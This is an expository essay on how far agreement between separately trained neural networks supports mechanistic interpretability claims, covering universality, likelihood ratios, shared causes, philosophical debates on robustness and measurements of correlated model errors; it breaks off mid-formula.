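# Agreement between independently trained models as evidence for interpretability claims

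## What it means for two models to agree, and why it matters to interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Nobody designs these parts. They form as training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, to improve its outputs, and researchers have to identify them afterwards. Researchers usually start with a single network, and they tend to trust a finding more when it also turns up in separately trained networks. Two or more separately trained models agree when they show the same finding by a stated criterion.

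A study of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a typical case. GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A few neurons (single computing units) in its last layer have large weights, which training normally discourages, yet they have almost no direct effect on which token the model ranks highest. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out what these "entropy neurons" do. Before GPT-2 turns its internal vector into scores for 50,257 possible tokens, it rescales the vector to a standard size. The neurons add length to the vector in a few directions that barely affect the scores. The rescaling then shrinks everything else in the vector, which moves the scores closer together. This makes the prediction less confident, while the first choice mostly stays the same.

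Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which come from four other developers, and concluded that entropy neurons exist across model families. A reader could easily go further and conclude that the neurons are a working part of language models, rather than an accident of GPT-2 or of the method used to find them.

### The parts of a model, and two ways to test them

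A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, uses its weights to compute a new list, and passes that list on.

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The vector of activations at a layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

Modern language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the ones before it, then copies a processed mixture of their information to the current position. The second part works on each position separately, and its units are the "neurons" in the GPT-2 case. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual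 stream, which later layers use as input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. For example, a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set a stricter test, under which changing the feature must also change the related behaviour. They add that a direction that passes may still be only one of several ways the model encodes the concept.

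A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a good model completes "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work found a circuit for this in GPT-2, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) summarise in *The Same But Different*. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the name that remains.

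A seed is the random number that determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs of the same code on the same data with different seeds end with different weights, so comparing them is the simplest way to test whether a finding recurs.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what changes. The researcher replaces its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. Stolfo and colleagues held neurons at their average over 25,600 tokens of text and measured the change in the model's prediction error twice, once with the rescaling step free to respond and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed greatly, as expected if these neurons act through the rescaling step. Rai and colleagues describe a weakness of using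 the average. If a component's activations lie around a circle, their average is the centre, which may never occur when the model runs normally, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run instead of blanking it out. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and stores all the activations, then runs it on the same sentence about Italy, which yields "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Italian run with one component's activation taken from the French run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carries something the answer depends on. Patching in this direction finds components that are at least partly sufficient to restore a behaviour, whereas ablation finds components that the behaviour needs.

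### From convergent learning to universality

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, each from a different random start. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether the networks had also learned the same features, they matched each unit with the unit in another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the same images. In the first layer, the correlations for these best matches ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. They concluded that the networks share a core set of features, but that some rarer features appear in one network and not in another.

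Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the idea part of a research programme in *Zoom In*. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features connect into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis. To support it, they offered what they called anecdotal evidence that four image models of different design all contained curve detectors and detectors for places where fine detail meets smoothness. They also recognised that correlated units, such as those in the 2015 study, could not settle the matter, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs and still be different features.

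*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis, which differ in how much must match between models. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each model implements with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiments on small networks favoured the weak version and counted against the strong one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a criterion somewhere between the two, under which two networks trained from different seeds have learned the same features if some rotation of one network's activation space aligns its feature directions with the other's. One testable implication is that, once the rotation is applied, tools that work on activations should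 transfer between seeds better than tools that work on weights. Barez and colleagues still list universality among four core hypotheses of the field that nobody has rigorously proved.

Agreement between models matters because much of the detailed interpretability work uses toy or small models. Rai and colleagues point out that if features and circuits are universal, the lessons carry over to large models that nobody has examined, and otherwise each model and each task needs its own investigation. Olah and colleagues imagined that universality could lead to a "periodic table of visual features". Without it, researchers would pick a few models of special importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Whether models agree also affects what researchers should work on now. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) argues that without common representations, it may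 be better to develop methods that work directly on large models than to keep dissecting small ones.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that universality would still matter even if automated tools could soon map every new model and findings no longer needed to carry over. Separate maps would not explain what makes two models alike, which is part of what a science of models should explain. That seems right, though universality would then matter less as a way to save labour.

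### Three conclusions that people draw from agreement

Researchers use agreement between models to support three different conclusions. The most modest is that the mechanism exists in the model being studied and does what the researcher says. A broader one is that the finding will hold in networks nobody has examined yet. The most ambitious is that the networks agree because they have learned something true about their subject matter, rather than a quirk of their training data. Evidence for one of these conclusions does not necessarily support the others.

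A finding can be true of one model and fail in another trained on the same task. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example to work out which reordering of five objects results from doing one reordering after another. They analyzed one network and confirmed by ablation that it turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and uses the product to find the answer. This account of that network is about as secure as interpretability gets. But several sets of matrices suit the task, and which sets a network used, and how many, varied with the random seed. A researcher who had studied one network and predicted the same matrices in another would often have been wrong, however good the original work.

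A pattern can also recur reliably while the description of it is wrong. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. At the level of attention heads and whole layer halves, the circuits were highly consistent within a task, and for most tasks knocking them out substantially reduced accuracy. Yet knocking out the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy by about as much. The components mattered, but calling them the circuit for one particular task claimed too much, and finding them again would not have exposed the error. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two separately trained systems could converge on the same internal distinction even though no adequate human description of it exists, in which case any label a researcher gave it would be inaccurate despite the systems' agreement.

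Agreement between models can reflect their training data rather than the world the data describes. In many language models, for example, the representations of the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often two months appear near each other in text, which depends, to a good approximation, only on the number of months between them. The paper proves that a simple word-embedding model, which learns one vector per word from such counts alone, must then place the months on a closed loop. The predicted shape matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. Any number of models trained on ordinary text should therefore show the circle, so their agreement is evidence about text rather than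 evidence that they have discovered the cycle of the year.

However, the same study found that the circle survived when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They explain that many other words also vary with the time of year, so the seasonal pattern runs throughout the vocabulary. Here the seasons themselves cause the quirk in the data, and the ambitious conclusion may well be correct. But the evidence for it comes from analyzing the text, and counting agreeing models could not have replaced that analysis. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and shows, among other results, that the circle of fifths, the traditional ordering of musical keys, emerges in learned representations of chords. That regularity presumably comes from how people compose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of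 Deep Learning* (2026) draws the general conclusion that if the insides of networks mainly reflect the structure of data, studying networks may be a way to study data.

### Five ways for two mechanisms to correspond

All of this assumes that we can tell when two models contain "the same" thing. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in a given layer of one network need not do the same job as head 3 in another. Trott borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cell types by properties such as function, timing and connections, and proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond.

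The first kind of agreement is in function. Gould and colleagues describe "successor heads", attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February". A head qualifies if it favours the correct next item over every other item of its kind for more than half of a fixed list of numbers, days, months and letters. Such heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights).

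Models can share a function without having it in the same place. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied "retrieval heads", which copy a wanted passage out of a long text. They found these heads in all four model families they examined, where they made up about 3% to 6% of the heads, and they call them universal. They also scored every head in each model and compared the resulting maps. The maps correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its later variants but below 0.1 between families, so the families share the function but not its location. The high correlation is weak evidence of convergence because the variants were derived from the base model's weights.

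Corresponding mechanisms can also emerge at similar points in different models' training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked Pythia models of different sizes over 300 billion tokens of training. Name mover heads, which copy "Mary" into place, appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. Later in training, one head sometimes replaced another, but the overall procedure stayed the same.

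Trott's relational axis concerns how a component connects to others. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, count as induction heads partly because they depend on another head that looks one token back. Zhang and colleagues found relational agreement between GPT-2, trained on English, and a Chinese-only model of the same architecture and size. The two models use nearly the same circuit for the Susan-and-Mary task, with heads of the same kinds feeding one another in the same order. But GPT-2 has heads that push against the correct name at the end, which the Chinese model lacks, and the Chinese model has a head that suppresses the repeated name by a different route. Shared sentences cannot explain the similarity, because the models learned from different texts in different languages, but their shared architecture might.

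The remaining axis, which Trott calls configurational, is a component's place in weight space or activation space, where it has a characteristic geometric signature. Entropy neurons are a good example. In every model Stolfo and colleagues examined, these neurons' output weights point in directions that the model's own scoring step nearly ignores. Because the reference directions are defined within each model, researchers can compare two networks without first rotating one onto the other.

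Trott argues that two components must at least do the same job to count as the same mechanism. Arising at the same moment in the same layer is not enough, and components that do the same job in different places arguably still qualify. Agreement in other respects, such as when and where the components arise, makes the identification more convincing, and it is also informative when they agree in some respects but not others. Trott acknowledges that his own test case does not meet the minimum. Across seeds of Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token agree closely in when they appear and much less in where, but he identified them by their attention patterns alone and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

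## How far agreement should raise confidence

Even when several models meet a clear criterion for "the same finding", their agreement can be weak evidence for a claim, because they might have agreed even if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the agreement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. With a ratio of 9, a claim that had a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9) reaches even odds.

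Stegenga and Menon (2017) show in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied if two conditions hold. If the claim is true, learning one piece of evidence must not change the probability of another, and the same must hold if the claim is false. For agreement between models, the second condition is the main worry. It requires misleading results from different models to be independent, but shared training data can produce the same misleading result in every model, and so can a faulty tool that the researcher applies to all of them.

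### A worked example

A hypothetical test checks the claim that a certain type of language model contains a certain kind of attention head. If the claim is true, every model of that type passes. If it is false, each model still passes with probability 0.3, because other heads sometimes behave similarly on the test sentences.

One passing model gives a ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If errors are independent, the probability that three models all pass by mistake is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which gives a ratio of about 37, and ten models give a ratio of about 169,000, enough to overcome almost any initial doubt.

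The classic argument for seeking agreement is that if each of n methods independently goes wrong with probability p, all of them go wrong together with probability pⁿ, which shrinks with every method added. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, summarises Wimsatt's reasoning this way. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" on a phenomenon.

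Now suppose that, if the claim is false, there is also a probability b = 0.1 that a common cause makes every model pass. For instance, the test sentences may be so repetitive that any model passes. With the remaining probability of 0.9, the models err independently as before. The ratio for n agreeing models is then

1 / (b + (1 − b) × 0.3ⁿ)

| Agreeing models | Independent errors only | Common cause with b = 0.1 | Common cause with b = 0.01 |
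|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 37 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 10 | 100 |

Adding models shrinks the term with 0.3ⁿ towards zero but does not change b, so the ratio can never exceed 1/b. With b = 0.1, the limit is 10, and four models already give 9.3. Going from three agreeing models to ten would raise the ratio from 8 to about 10, while a control that cut b to 0.01 would raise it to 27 with the same three models. To cut b that far, the control would have to detect the common cause about nine times in ten.

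Nobody knows b exactly, though researchers can measure some of the dependence between models, as the next section describes. Even a rough guess is useful because it limits the ratio. If a researcher thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the method would produce the pattern in every network, whatever the networks contain, no number of agreeing models can raise the ratio above 20.

Dependence can also make two pieces of evidence together lower the probability of a claim that each raises alone. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%, and multiplying the likelihood ratios would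 give 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived. Still, the ratios do not multiply even though the hair test and the blood test share no equipment or theory, which is what many philosophers had meant by independent evidence. Separate training runs are independent in a similar physical sense, but their errors may not be independent.

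### Causes that models and studies share

In the formula, b covers anything that could make all the models agree on a false claim. The causes it includes depend on which of the three conclusions from the previous section the agreement is meant to support: existence in the model under study, extension to other networks, or truth about the subject matter.

| Common cause | How it produces agreement | What it undermines |
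|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every model learns the same regularity, or the same quirk | Truth about the subject matter, and extension to models with other data |
| Objective | The training task rewards the same trick in every model | Truth about the subject matter, and extension to models with other tasks |
| Architecture | One design makes one solution easy to learn | Extension to other designs, and truth about the subject matter |
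| Ancestry | Models start from the same weights, or learn from another model's outputs | Extension to unrelated models, and truth about the subject matter |
| Test inputs | Two properties occur together in the inputs, so different features look alike | All three claims |
| Analysis method | The method yields the pattern whatever the network contains | All three claims |
| Selective reporting | Researchers publish matches and leave out failures | Mainly extension to other models, but all three if they also tried many analyses and kept the best |

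Training data, objective, architecture and ancestry affect the models themselves, so a mechanism that results from them really exists in the models. Suppose ten image classifiers recognise cows by the grass in the background, because most of their training photographs show cows in fields. Their agreement is good evidence that classifiers trained on these photographs rely on grass. It is worthless as evidence that grass is part of what makes an animal a cow, because the photographs would have produced the same agreement whether or not that were true. For this second claim, b is close to 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. Later sections describe experiments in which researchers deliberately plant shortcuts like this one.

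A shared cause creates a sampling problem for the claim that a finding extends to other networks. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and asks what population a given set of models represents. He compares this to a problem in cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Ten seeds of one architecture are a reasonable sample of that architecture's training runs, but not of architectures in general. For example, entropy neurons depend on the rescaling step, so an architecture without that step could not contain them, no matter how many current models do.

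A shared cause can also be a good reason to expect a finding in other models. Trott suggests that induction heads recur because finding an earlier copy of a sequence is an obvious way to predict what comes next, which is what training rewards. If so, agreement between models is a reason to expect induction heads in other models with the same objective, but not necessarily in networks that do something else.

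Test inputs, analysis methods and selective reporting are more damaging because they affect the study rather than the models. In a well-known example from biology, electron microscopes in the 1950s and 1960s showed a previously unknown structure inside bacteria, which biologists named the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon recount that Fitz-James, one of its main proponents, saw it using several techniques for preserving cells, with both light and electron microscopes, and even in stained living bacteria. Others purified mesosomes from several species and tried to work out their function. New methods of preserving bacteria later helped convince most scientists that the structures were artefacts of sample preparation. Stegenga and Menon call the shared preparation an "inferential bottleneck". All the evidence depended on it, so using new microscopes and new species could not reveal the error.

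When researchers run one interpretability tool on ten models, all ten results depend on that tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence unless there is good reason to trust the tool. Stegenga and Menon give an example of a harmless shared dependence, in which two instruments both rely on wave optics, a theory too well established to be a realistic source of error. Most tools for finding features in a network are not that well supported.

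An argument is weaker when all its evidence depends on one step, but its conclusion may still be true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. All six relied on the same purification. Critics replied that the samples could contain up to 5% undetected protein, and that this protein might be causing the change. That was a reasonable criticism of the method, although the conclusion about DNA was correct.

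### The debate about robustness

Philosophers call a result robust when different methods or models lead to it, and they have argued for decades about how much evidence robustness provides. Much of the debate goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every mathematical model of a population simplifies, so a result may depend on the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase comes from old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and Levins did not mean the method to guarantee the truth.

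Levins's main example was the proposition that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions. Two models gave this result, one with a few distinct habitats and the other with a continuous range of environments. But both assumed that populations would move towards whatever was optimal, and neither included genetics. Levins therefore added a model with one gene in two versions, which also supported the result. This third model was valuable because it dropped an assumption that the other two shared.

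Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. The standard equation for a population that grows towards a limit and a model of many predators and prey both implied that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations. But in both models, the growth rate parameter also unintentionally determined how fast a population crashes when it exceeds its limit. Adding outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result. The models agreed because they shared this flaw, which acted much like the common cause in the worked example.

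Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, criticized the method. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, sets out their argument as three cases. If we know that one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement does not make the result true. If we do not know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. According to Schupbach, Orzack and Sober also objected that models built around a shared assumption are not independent.

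Levins replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a part V that varies. If C implies a result when combined with every admissible V, then C alone implies it. Nobody can try every V, but getting the same result across a wider range gives more confidence that C is responsible. We still need observation to tell whether C is true. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, also defended the method and argued that robust theorems have some confirmation.

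The reply applies quite well to neural networks. When researchers train the same architecture on the same data with many seeds, the data, objective and architecture are the core, and the starting weights vary. Agreement between the runs supports the claim that this way of training tends to produce this mechanism, but it cannot show that the data describe the world correctly, because the data are part of the shared core. Orzack and Sober's objection is therefore strongest against conclusions about the world.

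Climate science had a similar problem. Schupbach cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles relying on agreement between models to inspire confidence. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined whether agreement makes a prediction likely to be true, should significantly increase scientists' confidence in it, or makes their claim to have evidence for it more secure. Parker identified conditions under which arguments for these conclusions work, but found that agreement between climate models did not justify any of the three for interesting predictions. The predictions could still be right, but scientists needed other reasons to believe them, such as evidence that the models represent the relevant processes well.

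### Agreement that eliminates a rival

Schupbach thinks the search for independence is a mistake. His example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant and at first attributed it to that pollen's unusual size and shape. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled this out. Powdered minerals also moved, so the cause was not a vital force in living matter either. Later experiments varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century the best remaining explanation was Einstein's, that invisible molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

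These experiments were far from independent. Many were nearly identical except for the particle, and if the motion had come from a force in pollen, seeing it in one plant's pollen would have made it more likely in the next plant's. For Schupbach, a new observation counts when the favoured explanation predicts it and a surviving rival predicts that it won't occur. The gain in confidence depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results.

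In the worked example, 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and each claim is tested on three models. The models agree on all 100 true claims. Of the 900 false claims, they agree on 90 because of a common cause and on about 22 by chance. Only 47% of the claims with agreement are therefore true, compared with 10% of all claims. Testing seven more models removes the 22 chance agreements and raises the share to 53%. A control that eliminated the common cause would instead remove the 90 agreements due to that cause and raise the share to 82%.

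The most useful additional model is often one that differs from the first only in the one feature that might explain any agreement between models. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a Chinese-only model, which differed mainly in its training text. An English model from another developer might have differed from GPT-2 in many more ways, but shared English sentences could still have explained any agreement.

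Stegenga and Menon accept that independence provides less support than people expect from agreement, but maintain that it guarantees some. They also concede that experimenters can rarely verify the required conditions. This is a practical reason to prefer Schupbach's approach in interpretability, because a researcher can name a rival explanation and design a test for it, but can't show that ten models would err independently without knowing every way they might err.

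Elimination works less well when the models are meant to represent something else. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that Brown's particles moved in the actual world, while agreement between epidemiological models is a fact about models. A treatment's actual success cannot by itself explain why several models predict success, because the explanation also requires that the models be adequate for the question, and not by luck. Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions fail in many such cases, particularly when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system.

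Neural networks are the objects under study, like the particles, when the claim is about what networks contain. For a claim about the world, they are more like the epidemiological models, and the researcher must also explain why their representations would track the facts. Harris imagines a detective who knows that everyone in a room will name the same suspect, whether or not they saw the murder, so any interview after the first is pointless. Networks that have all learned from the same mistaken text are much like the people in that room.

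Harris also describes a room in which exactly one person saw the murder, but the detective does not know who. If everyone there names the same suspect without colluding, the agreement is strong evidence because the witness is among them. Schupbach's account cannot explain this, because the others are guessing or lying, so it cannot be true that everyone names the suspect from knowledge. Elimination is therefore only one way agreement can be informative.

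Ramirez (2026) makes a broader criticism from vision science, arguing in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles* that convergence cannot be a general test of whether evidence is valid. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by how far apart each places the same inputs. Ramirez uses brain recordings and simulations to show that similar results can support incompatible conclusions about the underlying neural code, and that changing the assumptions about noise can reverse a conclusion. He proposes explicitly modeling how a supposed representation, the noise and the measurement would together produce the data. This goes further than Schupbach, who requires only that rival explanations predict different observations, but researchers often need a model of the measurement to identify those observations.

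### When models disagree

In the worked example, a true claim holds in every model, so a clear failure in one model refutes it. But that failure refutes only the claim that all such networks share the mechanism, not the account of any one network, as the varying matrices of Chughtai and colleagues illustrate.

Real tests also miss some true findings. Suppose that a true finding shows up in each model with probability 0.9 instead of 1, and the other numbers stay the same, with b = 0.1. If all ten models show it, the likelihood ratio is only about 3.5. If nine of the ten do, the ratio is about 3,100, because a common cause that affects every model cannot explain nine out of ten, and nine independent errors are very unlikely. If the common cause also misses each model with probability 0.1, the ratio for nine out of ten drops to about 10. An exception therefore strengthens the evidence when the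 claim allows for it and the rival explanation does not.

The pattern of exceptions can also identify the cause. Schupbach notes that Brownian motion persisted when experimenters changed the type of particle but varied with the particle's size and the liquid's temperature, which fitted an explanation based on molecular motion. If a feature appeared in every network trained on one dataset and in none trained on another, the dataset would probably be the cause. A single failure among models that differ in many ways is less informative, because the cause could be the data, the design or a test that does not suit the new model.

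This last possibility makes it easy to dismiss unwelcome results. Stegenga and Menon mention that the evidence for mesosomes was not entirely consistent even at the time. According to one historical study they cite, biologists treated the agreements as proof that the structure was robust and attributed the disagreements to different experimental set-ups. Interpretability researchers can avoid this by deciding, before they test a new model, what result would count as a failure.

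## How independent separately trained models are

Two networks are separately trained if each has its own training run. Their errors may still not be independent, because the two runs can share everything except the random seed.

### A ladder of separation

The table lists ways in which two models can differ, roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| What changes | What usually stays shared | Common cause it can rule out |
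|---|---|---|
| Seed for the starting weights | Data, data order, objective, architecture, size | The same starting weights |
| Data order | Data, objective, architecture, size | The same sequence of examples |
| Size | Data, objective, general design | A side effect of one width or depth |
| Architecture | Data, objective | A design that makes one solution easy |
| Training data | Objective, architecture, often the type of source | A quirk of one dataset |
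| Developer | Often web text, general design and objective | One company's private data, code and training recipe |
| Modality, such as images instead of text | The world as people record it | Patterns that exist only in text |

None of these changes affects the test inputs or the analysis method, which researchers have to vary separately.

A researcher can make most of the smaller changes one at a time, but switching to another developer's model changes many things at once, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Many developers collect text from the same public websites, so their datasets overlap by an unknown amount. Some start from another company's released weights, and some train on the outputs of other models.

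Comparing models' wrong answers can reveal links between them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected, since one appears to build on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

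Models trained on different data or modalities can also be less independent than they seem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites similar representations in networks trained on ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs, and Places-365, which contains scenes. Both datasets consist of pictures that people chose to take. Image and language models share even less, but *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found that researchers could raise or lower their agreement by selecting particular test images.

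### Sets of models that differ by seed

Researchers have trained sets of models to study the effect of the seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, each trained from a different seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It includes about 7,000 snapshots from the new runs, so others can check whether and when a finding appears during training.

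The Pythia runs learned at similar rates, but their answers to two sets of science questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in training error and ended with unusual accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those two runs could easily have mistaken its peculiarities for properties of the architecture.

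Researchers can use these sets to test whether a finding depends on chance differences between runs, but not whether it depends on the training data, because all 50 Pythia runs used the Pile, a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens. The DataDecide set helps test this because it includes models of the same design trained on different datasets.

Models described as having different seeds may still share starting weights, so this needs checking. The Pythia collection includes three 160-million-parameter models that supposedly have different starting weights from the original but the same data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that all three had trained from the original model's starting weights. Their first snapshots differed from the original's, but by the next snapshot the weights matched exactly. The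 final models still carried traces of those weights in parts of the network that the training text never reached. Any test of different starting weights that used these models therefore compared models with the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues also checked three models from the main set, which varies both starting weights and data order, and those did have different starting weights.

### How often models make the same mistakes

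Wrong answers are a better test of independence than right ones. Two models may both give the right answer because it is right, but if they give the same wrong answer, something else must explain it, even if only luck.

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

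Models agreed more often when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with 2 percentage points more agreement. When one model had average accuracy, an increase of one standard deviation in the other's accuracy was associated with a rise in agreement of more than 5 points. Choosing two highly accurate models from different companies is therefore not a reliable way to get independent errors.

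Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The standard correction, called error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

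If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' modified version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. To calculate the expected agreement, they assume that unrelated models spread their probability for wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

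Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Both studies' baselines assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is unrealistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive, and people who had never met might choose it too. Agreement above the baseline therefore shows that the models' errors are not independent, but not that the models share training data.

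For evidence, the dependence matters whatever its source. Suppose that n estimates are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Averaging them is then worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that level, estimates from 30 models carry as much information as about 1.65 independent estimates, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1/0.591, or about 1.7. A common cause puts the same kind of limit on the likelihood ratio.

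The correlation between models varies greatly with the task and the models compared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, but 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Researchers therefore need to measure dependence for the models and task they are using.

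The value of agreement between models is limited by the probability that they all err together, which the average correlation between pairs can greatly understate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them failed on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 0.11%. Using only one model from each provider did not close the gap. Some of the shared failures may come from mistakes in the answer key.

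### Errors inside the models

Interpretability claims are about what happens inside a model, where errors might be more independent than in its answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on 15 models from five families in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

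After the researchers adjusted both methods to label statements true equally often, pairs of probes both labeled a false statement true 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. The probes' rate was lower almost entirely because they were more accurate. The correlation between errors was similar, at 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers.

If two probes accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false statement is

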